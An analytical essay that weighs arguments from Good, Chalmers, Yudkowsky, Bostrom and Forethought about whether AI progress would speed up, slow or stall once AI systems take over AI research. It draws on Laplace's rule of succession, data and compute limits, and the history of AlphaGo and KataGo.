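Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He took for granted that there would still be better designs to find.

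Yudkowsky refers readers to a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, which considers how Good could be wrong. Chalmers saw little reason to believe that human intelligence is already close to the highest possible level, and thought it would be surprising if evolution had "recently hit or come close to an upper bound in intelligence space". He found it about as implausible that the limit on what people can build happens to lie exactly at human level, but he was more worried about diminishing returns.

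Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty of building intelligence has "no known reason to possess the specific irregularity of curving sharply upward" just past human level. His evidence is that evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI on the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if the remaining step took another ninety. That step would have to be easy for evolution and hard for engineers, for some reason that nobody has observed. He wrote that "specific complex irregularities with no observational support have low prior probability". He added that the curves are bound to be irregular somewhere, so a sudden jump in difficulty is fairly likely at some point but unlikely at any one point named in advance.

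In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares progress in AI to a railway journey: "The train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station." In the chapter *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, he calculates the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. He calls it "a very unsafe assumption" that the step beyond human level must be harder than the step up to it. This is weaker than claiming the step is easy. He also writes that it is hard to predict how difficult it will be to improve the algorithms of the first AI at about human level.

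Bostrom's most detailed example of research getting easier once AI reaches human level is brain emulation, a computer copy of a scanned brain. Scanning is the hard part. Once a copy runs, programmers can look for efficiency improvements in software that nobody has tried to optimize. He expects progress to become harder again after they have made the obvious improvements. The example fits language models poorly, because researchers have worked from the start to make the models' software efficient.

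All three wrote before the Transformer existed and were arguing about intelligence in general. The evolution of the brain is decent evidence that nothing special happens at human level, but much weaker evidence about how many better ways of training a neural network remain to be found.

### A calculation with Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability for something that has worked every time so far. Let p be the unknown chance that an attempt succeeds, and suppose that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n successes and no failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to pⁿ, and the average value of p is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the next attempt fails is therefore

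1/(n + 2)

If each doubling of training efficiency counts as a success, the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies for 2012 to 2023 contains 14 complete doublings, so the chance that the next one fails is 1/16, or about 6 per cent. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the saving from GPT-2 to nanochat was about 100-fold. That is six complete doublings, so the chance that the next one fails is 1/8, or about 12 per cent.

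The size of the steps makes little difference to the estimate. Counted in gains of 10 per cent, the 22,000-fold record contains 104 successes. Seven more such steps make almost a doubling, and the chance that one of them fails is again about 6 per cent. After n successes, the chance of a stop somewhere in the next k steps is k/(n + k + 1), which is much higher over longer periods.

| Doublings so far | Stop at the next doubling | Stop within five doublings | Stop before the past gain is repeated |
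|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6% | 25% | 48% |
| 6 | 12% | 42% | 46% |

So even if the rule applied, it would make only an immediate stop unlikely. There would still be a nearly 50% chance that improvements run out before methods have improved as much again as they already have.

Neither the 6 nor the 12 per cent estimate is reliable, because doublings aren't independent trials. A single invention can supply several of them. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, replacing the LSTM with the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets, which is more than eight doublings. If we count only the two changes that supplied most of the gain as successes, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of failure. The record is also disputed. In small experiments, all the changes that Gundlach's team tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined. That is three complete doublings, for which the rule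 gives a 20 per cent chance of failure.

The rule also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, although researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. And it requires a definition of failure, because a doubling that hasn't arrived after five years may only be late.

The calculation also assumes that handover is like any other point in the sequence. If something about handover makes better methods harder to find, a long record of earlier success is much weaker evidence that progress will continue.

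### Why the two dates may be linked

Developers will automate research when AI systems are good enough to do it, and they improve those systems partly by using every better method they can find. Most of the better methods may therefore have been found by the time AI takes over research.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, made a similar point. Bostrom had imagined a system that reaches human level while knowing little, then masters the whole Library of Congress within weeks. The commenter asked why a system that could read so fast wouldn't have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Developers have since trained language models on much of the public web, long before those models could run a research programme, so the commenter was right about text. Another participant replied that some resources may become usable only at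 human level, for example because a capable system can earn money to buy hardware. They thought this would matter to a few people in a basement but not to a project with a government's budget.

Suppose that training a system able to take over AI research would require 10³⁰ operations with today's methods, but developers can afford only 10²⁷. Better methods would have to reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1,000 before developers could train the system.

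| Total gain that better methods can ever supply | What happens before handover | Gain left for AI to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Methods run out, and developers wait until they can afford 10²⁸ operations | None |
| 2,000 | Humans find a factor of 1,000 | 2 |
| 100 million | Humans find a factor of 1,000 | 100,000 |

If better methods can provide a total improvement of only a factor of 100, progress would stop while humans were still doing the research, and they would notice. The AI would then take over an exhausted field, which requires no coincidence. For progress to continue until the handover and end soon afterwards, the total improvement available must be slightly larger than the amount needed to reach the handover. A factor of 2,000 meets that condition, but only a narrow range of values does.

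The example is too simple, because the supply of better methods probably won't end suddenly. Each gain may take more work than the last, so a late handover would leave the AI with the harder discoveries. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of the returns to research from 1.7 to 1.2 for this reason. The link between the two dates is therefore a good reason to expect less acceleration after handover, but not a complete stop.

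There is no clear sign yet that researchers are running out of better methods. The best models have improved faster since 2024 than before, although bigger computing budgets contributed. A marked slowdown in the years just before a smarter system takes over research would be the best warning that few improvements were left to find.

### Research that outruns its computers

The second premise is true of the best possible method. But the methods researchers can discover also depend on the machines they have, since some methods show their value only in large training runs. Forethought considers the possibility that methods would have improved only half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve the returns to research, which Forethought accepts "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

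Handover could nearly stop the growth of compute relative to the pace of research, even if developers go on buying processors, because AI researchers are expected to work much faster than people and chip factories won't speed up at the same moment. If AI systems did ten years of research in one year, training compute would still grow only about 4.1-fold in that time, its usual yearly rate, or about 15 per cent for each year's worth of research.

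In calendar time, the effect is milder. Suppose half of the usual yearly gain depends on growing budgets and stays at its old pace, while the other half speeds up tenfold. Methods would then improve 5.5 times as fast as before. If budgets stopped growing, methods would still improve five times as fast. The dependence on compute is therefore a serious objection to an explosion, but it gives little reason to expect progress to stop.

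### Data above human level

Human-made examples lose much of their value around the time an AI system matches the people who made them, which is also roughly when the system could take over their work.

Forethought's essay calls this point the human-quality ceiling. Filtering removes text far below the ceiling, and rewriting adds text close to it. Developers have also begun to pay for examples that are very near it. According to the essay, OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. All these techniques transfer skill that people already have. A system better than any expert needs examples better than any that exist, and it has to make them itself.

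Forethought thinks this is harder but possible. A model can spend a long time on a problem and then learn from the result, so that it later reaches the same quality with less thought. It can also practise on problems that are easier to set and check than to solve. For example, a program can instantly multiply two 300-digit prime numbers to set a puzzle it already has the answer to, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Much of AI research is harder to check, because somebody usually has to carry out a research plan to find out whether it was a good one.

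According to Forethought, losing human examples slows every later step by about the same proportion, so it doesn't prevent acceleration. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.8 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months, and each is still quicker than the one before.

This depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by half at every step, progress would slow, and the same improvements would take 18, 20.3 and 22.8 months. The handicap could grow if good examples took more compute to produce as problems got harder. It could also shrink, because a better system makes better examples. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Forethought points out that training data in many fields is already close to the human ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which Forethought considers plausible, the whole effect is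 probably small.

### New techniques without textbooks

An AI system that invents a replacement for the Transformer could also become worse at research as a result. Today's models know the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answered questions and programs that use it in different ways, and no such material would exist yet for the replacement. Forethought compares this to general relativity, which physicists understand far better today than Einstein did in 1917.

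People can learn a new technique from one good paper and some practice. Current models need many more examples, and Forethought expects this weakness to last well beyond the handover of research to AI, until late in an intelligence explosion. It calls the resulting disadvantage a paradigm tax. An AI system could match human researchers when using methods they have written about at length, then fall behind them again once its own discoveries make those methods obsolete.

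This concern directly challenges the third premise. It is a reason research could slow down shortly after handover in particular, and it applies to AI systems much more than to people. Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment fits the concern, since its agents needed variants published by humans to keep improving. But those agents were far from able to take over research.

An AI system could write the missing material by working through many examples with the new technique. That takes compute, and models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people. Developers could also keep using the older technique until the new one's advantage outweighed the effort of learning it. This would avoid the worst of the slowdown from switching, but they would pass over some promising methods. The problem disappears once AI systems can learn from as few examples as people do, and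 making that possible would be one of the main aims of the research.

Forethought expects these effects to be fairly minor. It would be surprised if the loss of human examples and the lack of textbooks together more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, though it doesn't base this judgment on a calculation. Both mechanisms are plausible, and both would slow progress at about the time of handover without requiring a coincidence.

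### How much more a smarter researcher finds

The third premise is only that a smarter researcher would find at least as much as people would. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a forum post, argues more strongly that small differences in ability can have enormous effects. Its example is Einstein, who in 1905, while working full-time in a patent office, proposed that light comes in quanta, explained the random movement of particles in a liquid, and introduced special relativity. He presumably didn't have a much larger brain or much more data than other physicists.

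One commenter objected that, with so many able people now working in science, there should have been many more such breakthroughs since then, and concluded that the easy discoveries are gone. Another replied that easy discoveries could remain, because breakthroughs also require a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas, which may have become rarer. A better argument, from a further comment, is that Einstein was slightly ahead of everyone else, so he was the first to reach whatever lay just beyond them. His success therefore shows the advantage of being first and is little evidence of the value of intelligence as such.

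An AI system that surpassed the best human researchers would be in the same position. It would be the first to reach the training methods just beyond human ability, so it would probably make a burst of discoveries after taking over research. How long the burst lasted would depend on how many such methods there were.

A smarter researcher could also satisfy the premise and still achieve almost nothing extra. Yudkowsky calls this possibility an "intelligence fizzle" and rejects it. In a fizzle, an amount of work w brings a gain of only log(w), and putting that gain back into the research gives log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, the gain rises only from 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds add practically nothing. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one. Yudkowsky replies that evolution didn't need ten times as long for each further improvement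 in our ancestors' brains. He knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length.

The premise is weakest if the system that takes over isn't smarter in every way. Forethought says an intelligence explosion starts when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. AI systems could reach that point through speed and numbers while still being worse than people at some kinds of discovery. If the company then dismissed its researchers, or gave the AI systems all the compute for experiments, some methods that people would have found might be found much later or never. Companies can avoid this by keeping good researchers and letting them run experiments.

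### A stop, a slowdown, or a wait for a new approach

Several years without a large gain wouldn't prove that methods had reached their limit. Research might have slowed, or one approach might be exhausted while a better one remained undiscovered.

Progress can also continue forever and still amount to little. Chalmers gave the example of a 10 per cent improvement that leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. All of these improvements together come to only about 21 per cent. If each improvement were as large as the last but took longer, the total would have no limit.

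Early AI programs that proved theorems by trying every possible sequence of steps are a clear case of an exhausted approach. In Bostrom's example, each line of a proof has five possible choices, so a five-line proof takes at most 3,125 attempts, but a 50-line proof takes up to 9 × 10³⁴. A computer a million times as fast could manage only about eight more lines. The programs had looked impressive on small problems, but after that nobody could improve them much. Progress required methods that used knowledge of the problem to avoid most of the search. Similarly, variants of the LSTM brought little benefit before the Transformer replaced it.

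*Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that a shortage of training data would slow laboratories only until somebody invented methods that need less. People learn from much less data than current models do, so such methods are possible, and the field of AI has outlived several earlier approaches. According to the page, current techniques could still hit "some sort of wall" and give humanity a respite.

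It doesn't estimate how long the wait would be. Neural networks were marginal in AI research for decades, partly because computers were too slow and data sets too small. No researcher, however intelligent, could have trained GPT-3 in 1990. A smarter system should shorten the wait if progress depends on a new idea, but will help much less if it depends on hardware.

The coincidence argument is therefore fairly good evidence that progress wouldn't stop completely at handover. It is much weaker evidence against a slowdown, because AI researchers would run short of new compute, human examples and explanatory text at about the same time, and these shortages would all be connected with handover. A stall that lasted until a new approach was found is harder to judge, because its length would depend on what was missing.

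### What happened in Go

The board game Go shows what can happen to training methods after an AI system passes human level. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. It had first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself.

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without data from human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It ran on four of Google's AI processors, while the older version had used 48.

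AlphaGo Zero made its own training examples. For each position, its neural network estimated how promising every move was and who would probably win. A search then used these estimates to look several moves ahead, which produced better move choices than the network alone. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the final result of the game. The next search started from a stronger network, so the examples kept improving. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on human games. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

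Ordinary improvements to the network kept working too. DeepMind measured playing strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 600-point lead means winning about 97 per cent of games. Switching to a network with residual connections added more than 600 points. Using one network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner added about 600 more.

Training a strong Go program also took less compute over time. In 2019 the programmer David Wu released KataGo, which became stronger than a leading open copy of DeepMind's method with about one fiftieth of the compute. So people were still finding better ways to train Go programs after the programs had passed the best human players.

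AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go, is good evidence against a barrier at human level, and it shows that a system can produce useful examples above that level. It doesn't test what happens when a smarter system takes over research, because people did all of the research and AlphaGo couldn't propose a better way to train a Go program.

Go is also unusually easy to learn by practice. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, and the rules determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, but a laboratory can't run millions of large training experiments.

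A program can have a serious weakness even when its results are scored clearly. In 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against the Go program KataGo by slowly surrounding its stones while distracting it elsewhere on the board. Researchers had found the weakness by training a program specifically to beat KataGo, which had not corrected it despite playing millions of games against itself. An AI system that judged new training methods only by its own tests could miss weaknesses in the same way, and it would have no final score like the one in Go to reveal them.
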